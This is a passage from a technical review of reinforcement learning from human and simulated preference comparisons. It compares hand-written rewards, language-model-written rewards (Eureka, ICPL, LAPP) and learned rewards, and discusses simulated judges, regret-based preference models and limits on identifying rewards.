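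These advantages do not affect the claim that comparisons can teach a behaviour, because somebody did teach it, but they weaken the claim that ordinary users could do the same in an hour. The contractors' results are somewhat reassuring, but the contractors worked from written rules for what to prefer, including tiebreakers. A user teaching a new behaviour would have to invent those rules along the way.

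The authors also decided whether the training had worked, which is a separate problem. A judge who has spent an hour looking for signs of a backflip is likely to see one in a movement that a stranger would call a fall. Fixing this would take much less work than the training did. The authors could show the finished videos to people who don't know the goal and ask them what the robot is doing. For a backflip, most viewers would probably agree with the authors. Agreement is less certain for "calm, low-effort motion", since a video doesn't show joint forces.

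### Choosing without a target

In all these experiments, the judges had a goal stated in words before training began. Interactive evolution, the method behind the image-breeding programs that Boden describes, doesn't require such a goal. Sørensen, Olsen and Risi (2016), in *Breeding a Diversity of Super Mario Behaviors*, used it to let casual users, who needed no knowledge of programming or of the field, create characters for the video game Super Mario Bros. The users picked the behaviours they preferred from a set, each controlled by a small neural network, and a program bred the next set from the chosen networks.

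The participants ended up with very diverse behaviours, which the researchers say automated methods would have struggled to produce. Their controllers also got as far through the game as those a program had evolved using a conventional written score. This study has an advantage over the author-judged demonstrations because outsiders made the choices.

It is harder to say whether users foresaw the behaviours. One user might have set out to breed a Mario that jumps constantly, while another might have kept choosing whatever looked funny and been surprised by the outcome. Either kind of user could produce diverse results, so the researchers would need to know what each person had in mind at the start.

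Interactive evolution also has no reward network to replace the user's judgments, so a person has to look at every generation. This is tolerable for a few dozen rounds, but it would be infeasible for the Hopper's 70 hours of practice.

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, avoid this problem by learning a model of human judgement, much as Christiano and colleagues do. However, they show the judge three items and ask which of the last two is more similar to the first, rather than which is better.

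The answers feed into a quality-diversity algorithm, which looks for many good solutions of different kinds. It keeps a grid in which each cell stands for one kind of solution. The program stores a new solution if its cell is empty or if it is better than the one already there. New candidates are random variations on the stored solutions, so the grid gradually fills and its contents improve.

Normally a programmer has to define the axes of the grid, and so decides in advance which differences count. Lehman and Stanley made the same kind of decision when they described a maze robot by its final position. Ding and colleagues learn the axes. A network gives each solution a position on a two-dimensional map, and training moves the positions until they agree with the judge. If the judge says that B is more like A than C is, the loss is

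loss = max(0, m + D(A, B) − D(A, C))

where D is the distance on the map and m is a fixed margin. Suppose that m is 1, and that A is currently 3 units from B and 2 from C. The loss is 1 + 3 − 2 = 2, so training pulls B towards A and pushes C away. Once the distances are 1.5 and 2.5, the loss is 1 + 1.5 − 2.5 = 0, and this answer has no further effect.

The program collects judgements at the start of the search and after 10%, 25% and 50% of it. The early solutions are random and mostly poor, and the differences among them may not be the ones that matter later.

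Ding and colleagues used a simulated judge that compared positions on two robot problems. In the first, the program had 1,000 judgements to find a smooth posture that let a flat arm with ten joints reach each point in the plane. In the second, a wheeled robot had to reach different parts of a maze, with 200 judgements. They then measured what percentage of a grid of true positions the solutions covered, counting either everything the search had found or only what it had kept at the end.

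| How the program measured difference | Arm, found | Arm, kept | Maze, found | Maze, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positions, written by a programmer | 79.5 | 79.5 | 52.7 | 52.6 |
| Judgements throughout the search | 77.3 | 59.9 | 51.3 | 27.2 |
| Judgements on random solutions only | 62.7 | 34.1 | 37.9 | 24.4 |
| No judgements (best of four versions) | 63.2 | 20.3 | 46.7 | 23.7 |

With judgements throughout, the search found nearly as much as it did with the true positions but kept much less, particularly in the maze. This shows that the learned map still treated some different positions as the same. Results in the maze varied by about five points between runs, so the advantage over the method without judgements is uncertain there. On the arm, the advantage was large and persisted when the researchers reversed 20% of the judge's answers.

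The simulated judge used a definition of difference written in code, so these tests show that the method can recover such a definition. The third problem, which was to find varied pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion, had no such definition. The program instead used 10,000 similarity judgements from a model trained on about 20,000 sets of three images that people had already labelled, so no one had to answer questions during the search.

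For each of 100 simple prompts, 50 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk compared a set of these pictures with the best-matching ones from the same number of random attempts, without knowing which was which. They found the first set more diverse in 67% of cases, against 25% for the second, and preferred it in 58%, against 32%. The robot demonstrations lack this kind of outside rating, though here it applies to pictures and not to an agent's behaviour.

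Ding and colleagues reverse the roles of people and code in PEBBLE, where a formula measures novelty and people judge what is good by making comparisons. In their method, people judge what counts as different, and a written score measures quality by how evenly the joints are bent for the arm and how closely the image matches the prompt for the pictures. For the prompt "an image of a bear in a national park", the finished grid ran from large bears to small ones in one direction and from rocky ground to green in the other. The prompt had fixed the subject as a bear, but nobody had asked for either of those scales.

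## Could the reward have been written by hand?

Christiano and colleagues doubted that anyone knew how to write a reward for a backflip, but OpenAI's account of the same experiments, which two of them co-wrote, gives a working one in its final footnote. The code is six lines of Python and took two hours to write.

### The backflip formula

At each step, the formula gives the Hopper

reward = backroll × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × drive + 0.05 × backslide)

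Backroll is the speed at which the robot's body turns backwards, and it is negative when the body turns forwards. The terms in the bracket give some backward turns a higher reward than others. Height is the height of the body. Drive is the sum of the three motor commands, each multiplied by the speed of its joint, so it is large when the motors push hard in the direction the joints are already moving. Backslide is the speed at which the robot travels backwards.

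Suppose the body is turning backwards at 4 radians per second, or nearly two-thirds of a full turn each second, with a drive of 1 and a backslide of 0.5. At a height of 1.2 metres, the bracket comes to 1 + 0.36 + 0.1 + 0.025 = 1.485, and the reward is 5.94. At 0.4 metres, the reward for the same movement is 4.98, so turning in the air is rewarded about a fifth more than turning close to the ground.

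The backroll term, which rewards backward turning speed, provides most of the guidance. Turning speed added up over time gives the total angle turned, so the robot gains reward with every backward turn but very little from rocking back and forth. Even a slight backward tip earns some reward, so the robot gets guidance from its first random movements.

The formula has no term for landing. A robot that lands on its head will probably stop turning, so the formula indirectly rewards landing on its foot, but not landing neatly. This may be why OpenAI found the result "a lot less elegant" than the flip learned from comparisons.

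The episode is close to a fair test of whether a behaviour is hard to code. The programmers succeeded, so writing a reward for a backflip is possible and not especially difficult. Still, the comparisons took less than an hour of judging and produced a better-looking flip.

That advantage is only a rough estimate. OpenAI shows one video of each flip, and the people who called one more elegant had produced both. Writing the reward in two hours also took a skilled programmer, whereas a judge doesn't need to program. But anyone can now copy the formula and train a Hopper without making any comparisons. With another afternoon, a programmer could have added a penalty for clumsy landings, which might have closed the gap in quality.

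### Better guidance and better goals

OpenAI also reports that comparisons sometimes worked better than the benchmark's own reward. This can happen in two ways. The judge may care about something the reward leaves out, in which case the comparisons supply a better goal. Or the judge may have the same goal but give credit for early steps towards it. Researchers call this reward shaping, and a programmer can also do it by adding terms for partial progress to the reward.

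The Ant, on which contractors did better than the simulated judge, is an example of shaping. Christiano and colleagues told contractors to prefer a robot that was standing upright, then one whose centre was higher, and to consider speed only if both or neither were upright. The benchmark reward already included a bonus for staying upright, but it helped less than these instructions.

One possible reason is that speed can outweigh a bonus for standing upright. If standing upright earns 1 point per step and speed earns 1 point per metre per second, an upright robot moving at 0.5 metres per second scores 1.5, and an overturned one sliding at 2 metres per second scores 2. The contractors' rule ranks the upright robot first, however fast the other one slides. But the researchers wrote that rule, and they could have programmed a simulated judge to follow it. The Ant result therefore shows the value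 of a good instruction at least as much as the value of human judgement.

Enduro awards points for passing cars, which an agent making random moves rarely does, so an agent that learns from the score has almost nothing to learn from at first. A simulated judge has the same problem, because it can't separate two clips that both score zero. The contractors were told to favour passing cars and not getting passed, but they tended to reward any progress towards passing, which gave the agent guidance that the score didn't. The agent trained on their comparisons outperformed A3C, a standard algorithm that learned from the game score.

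A hand-written reward could have taught this too. DQN, an older algorithm that learns from the game's score, did about as well as the agent trained by the contractors. Enduro also displays the car's speed, which a programmer could have used to reward driving faster, although Christiano and colleagues blanked out the speedometer to hide such clues from the agent.

In both cases, the researchers measured success with the hidden benchmark reward. Agents would not have scored higher because the human judges wanted something different from the benchmark, so the gains must have come from better guidance (or from luck, since each human result is a single run). Some of this guidance doesn't require a person. With 1,400 comparisons from a simulated judge, agents on the robot tasks did slightly better on average than agents trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the network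 learns to assign reward to whatever usually comes before a high reward.

PEBBLE's Walker, a simulated two-legged robot, is a clearer case of human comparisons supplying a better goal. When Lee and colleagues trained it on the benchmark's hand-written reward, it achieved the maximum score while walking on only one leg. After 200 human comparisons, it walked more naturally, on both legs. Better guidance towards the benchmark's goal could not explain this change, because walking on one leg already earned the maximum score. The researchers were again the judges, and their evidence is pictures and videos.

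A programmer could probably fix the Walker's reward by adding a penalty for uneven use of the feet, but somebody has to notice the problem first. It isn't obvious in advance that the robot can earn a high reward by walking on one leg. A judge who watches clips throughout training will see this and can respond at once, while a programmer has to watch the finished agent, work out which term is missing, and train again.

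### Rewards written by language models

Since 2023, programmers have been able to hand much of this revision to a language model. In *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 received a description of the task and the simulator's source code with the existing reward removed, and wrote 16 candidate reward functions. A program trained an agent on each one and measured how well the agent did the task. GPT-4 then received the best candidate and a record of how the value of each of its terms had changed during training, and wrote 16 more. *Eureka* ran five searches per task, each lasting five rounds.

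Ma and colleagues compared Eureka's rewards with rewards written by the experts who had designed the tasks. They reported that Eureka outperformed the experts on 83% of 29 tasks. In their detailed results, Eureka matched or beat the experts on all nine tasks in one benchmark and 15 of 20 in another. That is 24 of 29, or 83%, so the reported figure seems to include some draws. Eureka had the advantage of up to 400 attempts at each task, but the training settings favoured the experts because other researchers had tuned them for the experts' rewards.

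Eureka needs a measure of success before it starts. For the 20 two-handed tasks, somebody had already written a program that checked whether the robot had succeeded, and GPT-4 wrote the reward that guided the robot towards that goal. These results show that a language model can shape a reward as contractors did in Enduro, but not that it can work out what people want.

When Ma and colleagues wanted a humanoid robot to run in a particular way, a person had to watch it and describe what to change so that GPT-4 could revise the reward. Twenty people unfamiliar with the work then compared videos of the resulting robot with videos of one trained on the original reward. A large majority preferred the robot shaped by human feedback for its safer, steadier gait, even though it ran slightly slower.

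*ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) replaced Eureka's measure of success with comparisons. In each of five rounds, a language model writes six reward functions and a program trains an agent on each. The judge picks the best and worst of the six resulting videos, and the language model uses those choices to write the next six functions. Finding the best video takes five comparisons and finding the worst of the rest takes four, so each round takes nine and all five take 45. Choosing the best of the five winners takes another four, for a total of 49.

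The researchers tested the method on existing tasks, mostly with a simulated judge. The table gives scores on three of these tasks: the Ant, a running humanoid, and a simulated hand that turns an object. Higher scores are better.

| Method | Comparisons | Ant | Humanoid | Hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE, simulated judge | 49 | 5.99 | 3.67 | 0.26 |
| PEBBLE, simulated judge | 15,000 | 8.54 | 6.16 | 0.25 |
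| Language model without feedback | 0 | 9.35 | 8.31 | 9.48 |
| ICPL, simulated judge | 49 | 12.04 | 9.23 | 13.23 |
| ICPL, human judges | 49 | 11.14 | 8.39 | 10.74 |
| Eureka, using the true score | 0 | 10.86 | 9.06 | 11.53 |

Without any human comparisons, the language model's rewards beat PEBBLE, which used 15,000, on all three tasks. Most of ICPL's advantage over PEBBLE therefore comes from what the language model already knew about robots and rewards, possibly including rewards for these tasks. Human comparisons added a fair amount on the Ant and the hand but almost nothing on the humanoid. The scores overstate the language model's typical performance, because each is the best result from five experiments that each tried 30 reward functions. Yu and colleagues say that ICPL still beats the older methods on average scores.

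For a task without a score, they asked for a humanoid that jumps "like a real human". Two volunteers judged the videos. The early rewards often made the robot lift one leg and push off with the other. Later ones made it lower its upper body and jump with both legs. Twenty other volunteers compared the results with those the language model produced without feedback, and a clear majority preferred the jumps developed with human feedback.

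The reward that produced the human-like jump was written in code, even though that goal sounds impossible to code. The language model could write a suitable formula, but people had to identify which of its formulas was suitable.

### Correcting a reward instead of replacing it

Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, combine the two approaches in another way. They start with a rough reward from a programmer or a language model and train a network on comparisons to correct it:

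reward = rough reward + learned correction

For a robot arm that has to press a button or move an object, a rough reward might increase as the hand gets closer to the object. This trains the arm to reach the object but not to press or move it. In tests on two tasks, agents trained on rough rewards alone succeeded at most 60% of the time, while agents that also learned from comparisons reached 100%. Comparisons corrected an agent's behaviour even after the researchers reversed the sign of the rough reward, so that it favoured moving away from the object.

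The judge in these tests was a program that consulted the task's true reward, so the goal was already available in code. In a smaller test with people, five volunteers answered 400 comparisons to teach a robot arm to open a window. Their agents learned faster and succeeded more often than PEBBLE's with the same amount of feedback. However, the screen also showed each clip's total reward as a rough guide, so the volunteers were not judging purely by eye.

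The rough rewards were much worse when the agent had only camera images, because a programmer could refer only to the arm's position and the starting layout, not to the object's current position. The method still beat PEBBLE on these tasks, but the restriction shows how much hand-written rewards depend on information from the simulator.

### Preferences from a language model

A language model can also take the judge's place. In *LAPP* (Jian, Wei and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o mini compares pairs of clips. It doesn't watch video but reads tables of numbers, such as the robot's speed, height, tilt and foot contacts, together with a written description of the wanted behaviour and some criteria for judging. The instructions encourage it to change its criteria as the robot improves, for example by favouring standing first and a particular gait later. A network learns to predict its choices, as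 in the 2017 method, and the agent trains on a combined reward:

reward = β × learned reward + hand-written reward

The number β sets how much the comparisons count. It was 1 for most tasks and 50 for the backflip, where some terms of the hand-written reward were very large. A full training run cost about $2.50 to $3 in language model fees.

The most striking result is a backflip by a simulated Unitree Go2, a commercial four-legged robot. An agent trained with a hand-written reward and comparisons turned a full 360 degrees and landed safely. An agent trained with the same reward but no comparisons reached a maximum rotation of only 49.0 degrees on average, and one trained with a reward from Eureka reached 52.8. Jian and colleagues conclude that rewards written by people or language models cannot yet produce the flip.

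Their own paper contradicts the claim about people. It cites earlier work that taught a four-legged robot to backflip by dividing the movement into five stages and writing a separate reward for each. Jian and colleagues reasonably object that this takes expert knowledge and has to be tuned for each robot. But as with the Hopper's backflip, a hand-written reward works and only takes more effort.

LAPP's flip needed human help as well. The researchers wrote part of the reward, trained the robot to jump first, started some of its practice in mid-air, and made it lighter during training. They gave the other two agents the same help, so the agents can be compared fairly, but the human comparisons did not produce the flip on their own. The flip also depended on the design of the reward network and on which comparisons it was trained on. When the researchers used a simpler network that ignored the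 robot's recent past, the robot turned only 57.2 degrees. When they trained the network on comparisons from the whole of training instead of the latest ones, the robot turned 39.6 degrees.

Jian and colleagues also trained the robot to bound, with its two front feet landing together and then its two rear feet. They measured the gait with a formula that adds 1 whenever the front feet disagree about touching the ground and 1 whenever the rear feet do, and then averages over time. LAPP's robot had the lowest error, while Eureka's managed to match only its rear feet. This is good evidence that comparisons can be an effective way to teach a gait. But it isn't evidence that the gait is hard to specify, since the researchers specified it in one line. The obvious rival is a reward that subtracts this error while also rewarding speed. (The error alone would not do, because a robot that stands still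 on four feet has an error of zero.)

LAPP learned its reward from a language model's choices between clips, which the model based on a written description of the goal. No person judged any of the clips, so LAPP can't show that human judgement captures something beyond words. It does suggest that comparisons can be a useful way to turn a written goal into a reward, perhaps because the judge can keep changing what counts as progress.

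### Beyond code, or cheaper than code

Results in simulation mostly support the view that comparisons are a cheaper way to get rewards that somebody could have written. People have written working rewards for backflips by a one-legged robot and a four-legged one, and a language model has written one for a human-like jump. Language models have also made writing rewards much cheaper. Jian and colleagues paid about $3 for each Eureka search, whereas OpenAI's programmers spent two hours writing a reward in 2017. However, each search also has to train 80 agents. These experiments used models as old as GPT-4, so they probably understate what a current model could do.

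The opposing view is that a human judge can respond to things the writer of a formula didn't anticipate. The Walker's missing leg and the humanoid's odd jump support this, as does a drone study in which a hand-written reward agreed with people's choices only 60.7% of the time. But one formula's poor match doesn't rule out a better formula, and nobody has yet shown a behaviour that people taught by comparisons and that skilled programmers tried seriously and failed to produce.

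Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as writing a reward by hand. Ma and colleagues cite a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they designed rewards by trial and error, and 89% said the results were less than ideal. Such a programmer watches the agent, decides what looks wrong and changes the formula, so hand-writing already relies on the same human judgement as comparisons. If the programmer can keep revising, the two methods can probably reach many of the same behaviours, and comparisons are a faster way to use what the person sees. Comparisons have a much larger advantage if the programmer has to finish the formula before seeing the agent.

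Hand-written rewards can also specify some goals that human comparisons can't. In one of Yu and colleagues' tasks, a robot dog had to follow changing commands. They left this task out of their human trials because people could hardly tell from the videos whether the robot was obeying. A program can check this by subtracting the robot's speed from the commanded speed.

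## Experiments with simulated judges and the theory behind them

Most experiments on learning from comparisons replace the human judge with a program, called a synthetic oracle or a scripted teacher. The program adds up the benchmark's reward over each clip and picks the clip with the higher total. The reward network learns only from those choices.

### Why researchers simulate the judge

A simulated judge answers instantly, so researchers can repeat an experiment often enough to tell an improvement from luck. PEBBLE's main test covered three simulated robots, with ten training runs on each and up to 1,400 comparisons per run, for a total of up to 42,000. At the pace of the 2017 contractors, people would have needed 35 to 58 hours to answer 42,000 comparisons, and the same time again for each variation of the method.

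A simulated judge's hidden reward also lets researchers measure how well an agent has learned. They can score the trained agent on that reward and compare it with an agent that learned from the reward directly. When a person teaches a robot to flip, researchers can only watch the videos and form an opinion. In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) built a set of standard tests around simulated judges because human answers take too long to collect and nobody has access to the reward function in a person's head.

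A simulated judge needs a reward that somebody has already written. An agent trained this way may do something that nobody demonstrated and that its starting policy never did, but its goal is still one that a programmer could specify and reward. The hidden formulas can be very simple. In the 2017 robot tasks, they combined distances, positions and speeds, using nothing more complicated than a square or a product of two measurements. Christiano and colleagues point out that a simpler model than a neural network could have learned these formulas, and that they used a network so that the same system could handle goals like the backflip. Success with a simulated judge therefore shows that the algorithm can recover a goal from choices, but it is weaker evidence that the algorithm could do so for a goal that has no formula.

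### The benchmark results of 2017

On the eight robot tasks, agents that learned from 700 simulated comparisons nearly matched the average scores of agents that learned from the true reward, but their training was less stable and their results varied more.

The Atari games were harder. In BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 comparisons were enough to match or come close to ordinary reinforcement learning. In Seaquest and Q*bert, the agents eventually got near that level but learned more slowly. They never reached it in Space Invaders or Breakout, although they often cleared the first level of Space Invaders and scored 20 points in Breakout, or 50 with enough comparisons. Part of the difficulty may be that game scores change rarely, so the simulated judge sees ties between scoreless clips. Christiano and colleagues found that such ties were fairly common in some games but never a large majority.

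The researchers then removed parts of the system one at a time. When they compared single steps instead of clips on the robot tasks, the agents would have needed many more comparisons to do as well. A person may need a longer clip to understand what is happening, but the simulated judge doesn't, so the difference must come from how much the network learns from each comparison. Comparing two clips gives it information about up to 60 steps on each side instead of one.

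The most revealing change was to collect all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, two players hit a ball back and forth, and a player scores when the other misses. Agents trained only on these early comparisons sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any. They kept up extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events.

A paddle that moves at random misses most balls and hardly ever wins a point, so the early clips would have taught the network that missing is bad but given it very little evidence that scoring is good. Such a network would give its highest score to a flawless volley, a behaviour nobody had asked for. Had the comparisons continued, the judge would have seen volleys next to winning shots and preferred the winning shots.

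### PEBBLE's two additions

The Pong agent's early play was too poor to show the network what winning looks like. PEBBLE's exploration phase addresses this problem. Written as a formula, its reward for distance from familiar states is

exploration reward(s) = ln ‖s − s₍ₖ₎‖

where s is the current state, s₍ₖ₎ is the k-th nearest of all the states on record, and the bars stand for straight-line distance. Suppose that a robot's height is the only thing that describes its state, that the heights on record are 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 metres, and that k is 2. A hop to 1.3 metres is 0.2 from its second-nearest neighbour and earns ln 0.2 = −1.61. A hop to 2.2 metres is 1.1 from its second-nearest neighbour and earns ln 1.1 = 0.10. If the robot keeps returning to 2.2 metres, neighbours accumulate there and the reward falls, so the robot has to try something else. Summed over all states, this quantity estimates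 the entropy of the agent's experience, which is highest when the agent spreads its time evenly over the states it can reach.

The second addition lets the agent reuse past experience. The 2017 system learned only from fresh experience, because the learned reward keeps changing and old scores go out of date. Suppose an early reward network gave 0.8 to a step in which the robot lay on its back and kicked, and later comparisons brought this down to 0.1. An agent that reused the step with its old score would still be learning from the 0.8. PEBBLE recalculates the reward for every stored step whenever the network changes. This takes some computing but no human time, and it lets the agent use an algorithm that learns many times from the same experience.

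With 1,400 comparisons from a simulated judge, PEBBLE performed as well on all three robots as the same algorithm trained on the true reward. Lee and colleagues also rebuilt the 2017 method with a newer learning algorithm and gave it up to 2,100 comparisons, but it performed worse than that algorithm did with the true reward. PEBBLE also matched training on the true reward in six tasks with a simulated robot arm.

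Lee and colleagues tested each addition separately on the four-legged robot. Rescoring old experience improved performance significantly, and exploration improved it further. Exploration also helped the 2017 method on two of the three robots, so its benefit does not depend on the rest of PEBBLE. They suggest that exploration helps because a varied set of clips lets the judge teach a better-shaped reward.

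### Demonstrations when exploration fails

Varied behaviour helps only if some of it is worth preferring. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to get past ladders, ropes and enemies before scoring, and an agent that starts from random play almost never scores. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) first trained the agent to imitate recordings of an expert game tester. The agent then played the game, a judge (usually simulated) compared clips of its play, and training continued on the learned reward.

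Without demonstrations, agents made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, even with the full 6,800 comparisons. In Hero, extra comparisons didn't help unless the agent also had demonstrations. In Q*bert, agents with demonstrations and about 1,100 comparisons did better than agents with 6,800 comparisons alone. A fifth of the demonstrations, typically one recorded game, was enough for a significant improvement. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

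Agents that learned from both comparisons and demonstrations beat pure imitation in at least seven of the nine games, and played Pong and Enduro better than people. In Enduro, though, the demonstrations made the agents worse, because the expert was relatively poor at the game.

When an agent starts from recordings of human play, only the behaviour that goes beyond those recordings is undemonstrated. Demonstrations can also hold the agent back. In one version of the method, a program paired clips of the agent's early play with clips from the recordings and marked the human clip as better. This improved performance in the games where exploration was hardest but worsened it in Breakout. Good Breakout players knock a tunnel through the wall of bricks so that the ball bounces around behind it. The demonstrator hadn't done this, so the automatic comparisons favoured a weaker style of play.

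### How people differ from simulated judges

As in the 2017 experiments, Ibarz and colleagues found that human and simulated judges produced similar results in most games. Human judges produced better results only in BeamRider, and clearly worse ones in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

The contractors favoured clips in which the agent was exploring in particular directions, apparently to help it, much as the contractors in 2017 had favoured any progress towards passing a car in Enduro. This worked in Enduro, but here it created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive and useless behaviour. For example, if a judge prefers every clip in which the agent approaches a door, the network may learn to reward being near the door, and the agent can collect that reward forever by staying there. In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors also marked the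 agent down for dying, although dying doesn't lower the game's score.

Some human errors did no harm. In Q*bert, the reward network trained on contractors' comparisons didn't distinguish between colouring one tile and colouring two in a 25-step clip, but the network trained on the simulated judge's comparisons did. Over 1,000 steps, the rewards from both networks matched the game's score well.

In *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues tried to make simulated judges more realistic by giving each of them one human weakness or habit.

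| Simulated judge | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Perfect | Always picks the clip with the higher total reward |
| Noisy | Follows the Bradley-Terry model, so it errs more often on close pairs |
| Mistaken | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, even on obvious pairs |
| Short-sighted | Gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the next one |
| Skipping | Declines to answer if both clips are poor |
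| Tying | Calls a tie if the totals are close |

For the short-sighted judge, a step ten steps before the end of the clip counts for only 35% as much as the last one.

PEBBLE and an updated version of the 2017 method were both fairly efficient on two walking robots and two robot-arm tasks when the simulated judges answered accurately, but they often did badly when the judges were noisy or made mistakes. A 10% error rate is not extreme, since the 2017 system's allowance for random answers already implies that about 5% are wrong. On the four-legged robot, judges that skipped comparisons or called ties were more useful than the perfect judge, perhaps because forcing a choice between two nearly equal clips trains the network to exaggerate a trivial difference.

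These judges are still too easy a test. Apart from the short-sighted one, they all judge clips by exactly what the hidden reward measures, and their mistakes are random, so more comparisons will average them out. The contractors who created reward pits made the same mistake consistently, and more comparisons of that kind would only have reinforced it. But researchers still rely on the B-Pref judges. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts their weaknesses to a system in which users approve or reject one clip at a time.

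### Do people add up rewards?

The perfect judge prefers the clip with the higher total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people also care about where a clip starts and ends. In their example, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and another shows a car escaping from a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total because it contains no damage yet, but most people would prefer the second.

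They propose that people compare regret, which measures how far the agent's decisions fall short of the best possible ones. If actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

regret = V(start) − (R + V(end))

where R is the total reward within the clip, and V is the total reward that the best policy could still collect from a given state. Suppose that an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal five steps away, so V(start) is −5. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal. R is −2, V(end) is −3, and the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. In another clip it takes two steps away. R is again −2, but V(end) is −7, so the regret is 4. A judge who adds up rewards would choose between these clips at random. If the Bradley-Terry formula uses regret instead, it predicts that the judge will choose the first clip 98% of the time.

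To test this, Knox and colleagues taught people recruited on Mechanical Turk to drive a delivery van around a grid. The van had to reach its destination without hitting a sheep, and the instructions gave every reward as a sum of money. The final data had 1,812 comparisons by 50 people. The model that adds up rewards had an average cross-entropy loss of 0.62, which means it gave people's actual choices a typical probability of about 0.54. The regret model had a loss of 0.57, for a typical probability of about 0.57, while blind guessing would have a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.50. The regret model describes people's choices better, but neither model predicts individual answers well.

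The regret model also produced near-optimal driving policies more often when there were only roughly 20 to 90 comparisons. With 180 or more, both models always did, although the regret model's policies were usually slightly better.

If people judge a backflip by something like regret, they will mark down a clip that ends with the Hopper about to land on its head, while a program that adds up rewards may not. But the participants in the delivery study knew the rewards and could see the whole map, whereas someone watching a one-legged robot can only guess what the best policy could do next. Instructions probably matter too, because the 2017 contractors were told to judge only what they saw in the clip, which pushes people towards adding up rewards. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tests such an influence by giving people practice pairs, with feedback based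 on one of the two models, before they answer 50 real ones.

Cao and colleagues describe another way people's preferences differed from total reward. In some pairs from their human trial, most volunteers preferred the clip with the lower total, although both totals were on the screen, because the higher-scoring clip looked clumsy or indirect. The researchers don't report how common such pairs were. The agents trained on the volunteers' choices still learned the task as the true reward defined it, so the volunteers must have preferred the higher-scoring clip fairly often.

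### Recent tests with people

Direct comparisons between human and simulated judges are still small. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests one method with both kinds of judge on seven sets of recorded robot behaviour. The average score was 78.6 with the simulated judge and 75.5 with people. On four robot-arm tasks, where the human judges were four people from outside robotics, the scores differed by less than two points, well within the variation between runs. On one set of recordings of a two-legged walker, the score fell from 108.1 with the simulated judge to 90.8 with people. Using only a simulated judge would have been misleading for that task, although the paper calls the drop slight.

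*CRED* (2026) tested a method for choosing informative comparisons with 25 people recruited on a university campus, who answered six comparisons per task. In all but one of the tests, the rewards it learned correlated better with the true rewards than those learned by two rival methods. People can evidently convey something useful in six answers if the method chooses the questions well.

*Pref-GUIDE* (2025) converts people's live scores into preferences between moments of behaviour. On the more complex tasks, a version that pooled several people's feedback did better than expert-designed rewards based on distances and explored area. This is a stronger result than matching a simulated judge, because human feedback outperformed a serious attempt at a hand-written reward. But all three studies measured success against a reward that already existed, so they share the main limitation of experiments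 with simulated judges.

### How much the judge can convey

A choice between two options carries at most one bit, so the 900 comparisons used to teach the 2017 backflip carried at most 900 bits (about 1,430 if ties are allowed). If 5% of the answers are wrong, the limit falls to 0.71 bits each, or about 640 in total. Ibarz and colleagues put the rate of human feedback at "a few hundred bits per hour per human".

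If each of the Hopper's three motors received one bit of instruction per step, 900 bits would last only 300 steps, a tiny part of its 70 hours of practice. The comparisons also could not have set the reward network's weights individually, because there are 4,096 of them between its two hidden layers alone. Most of the movement's detail therefore came from optimisation in the simulator, where the physics determined which commands turned the robot over.

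Specifying a goal takes far less information, since twenty bits are enough to pick one behaviour from a list of a million. The calculation limits how much of the robot's way of moving can be attributed to the judge.

### Different rewards behind the same choices

Even unlimited comparisons may not settle what the judge wants. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) analyses which rewards remain possible given infinite data, and finds that there are often several. Some of the differences between them are harmless, since doubling every reward, for instance, doesn't change which policy is best.

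Adding a constant to the reward can reverse the task. For example, an agent might lose 1 point per step until it reaches a goal, where the episode ends. If the network adds 2 to every step, the agent gains 1 point per step instead. The predicted choices between clips of equal length stay the same, but the new reward makes the agent stay away from the goal forever instead of hurrying to it. Knox and colleagues saw this happen in their experiments, where the usual model performed catastrophically until they added a fix. The 2017 experiments avoided the problem because Christiano and colleagues had removed the early endings.

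A very consistent judge can also leave the goal uncertain. Suppose an agent can play safe for 0 points or take a gamble with an even chance of losing 10 or winning 11. The gamble averages 0.5 points, so it is the better option. If the prize were 9, the gamble would average −0.5, and playing safe would be better. In both cases, a judge who always picks the clip with the higher total will rank a win above the safe option and the safe option above a loss, so the agent can't learn from the comparisons whether to gamble.

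A judge's occasional errors could in principle show how large the gap between two clips is, because people make fewer errors when the gap is larger. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a judge would prefer the safe clip to the win about once in 60,000 comparisons with a prize of 11, and about once in 8,000 with a prize of 9. But 900 answers are too few to measure that difference. If the judge never compares mixtures of outcomes, the network's own tendencies will determine how much risk the agent takes.

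### Behaviours that nobody compared

Knox and colleagues prove that comparisons can identify the right behaviour under three conditions:

- The judge prefers the clip with less regret more than half the time, and is indifferent when the regrets are equal.
- The data contain every possible pair of clips of a given length, each infinitely many times.
- The learner searches all reward functions and discount factors, and chooses a combination that minimises the cross-entropy loss under the same model of the judge.

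The learned reward then has the same best policies as the true one. With unlimited data, the learned reward must predict the judge's choice correctly for every pair, so it ranks all the clips in the same order as the true reward. The clips at the top of that order have zero regret, which means they contain only the best actions. Since the data includes every possible clip, the top clips show every best action in every state, which is enough to construct the best policies.

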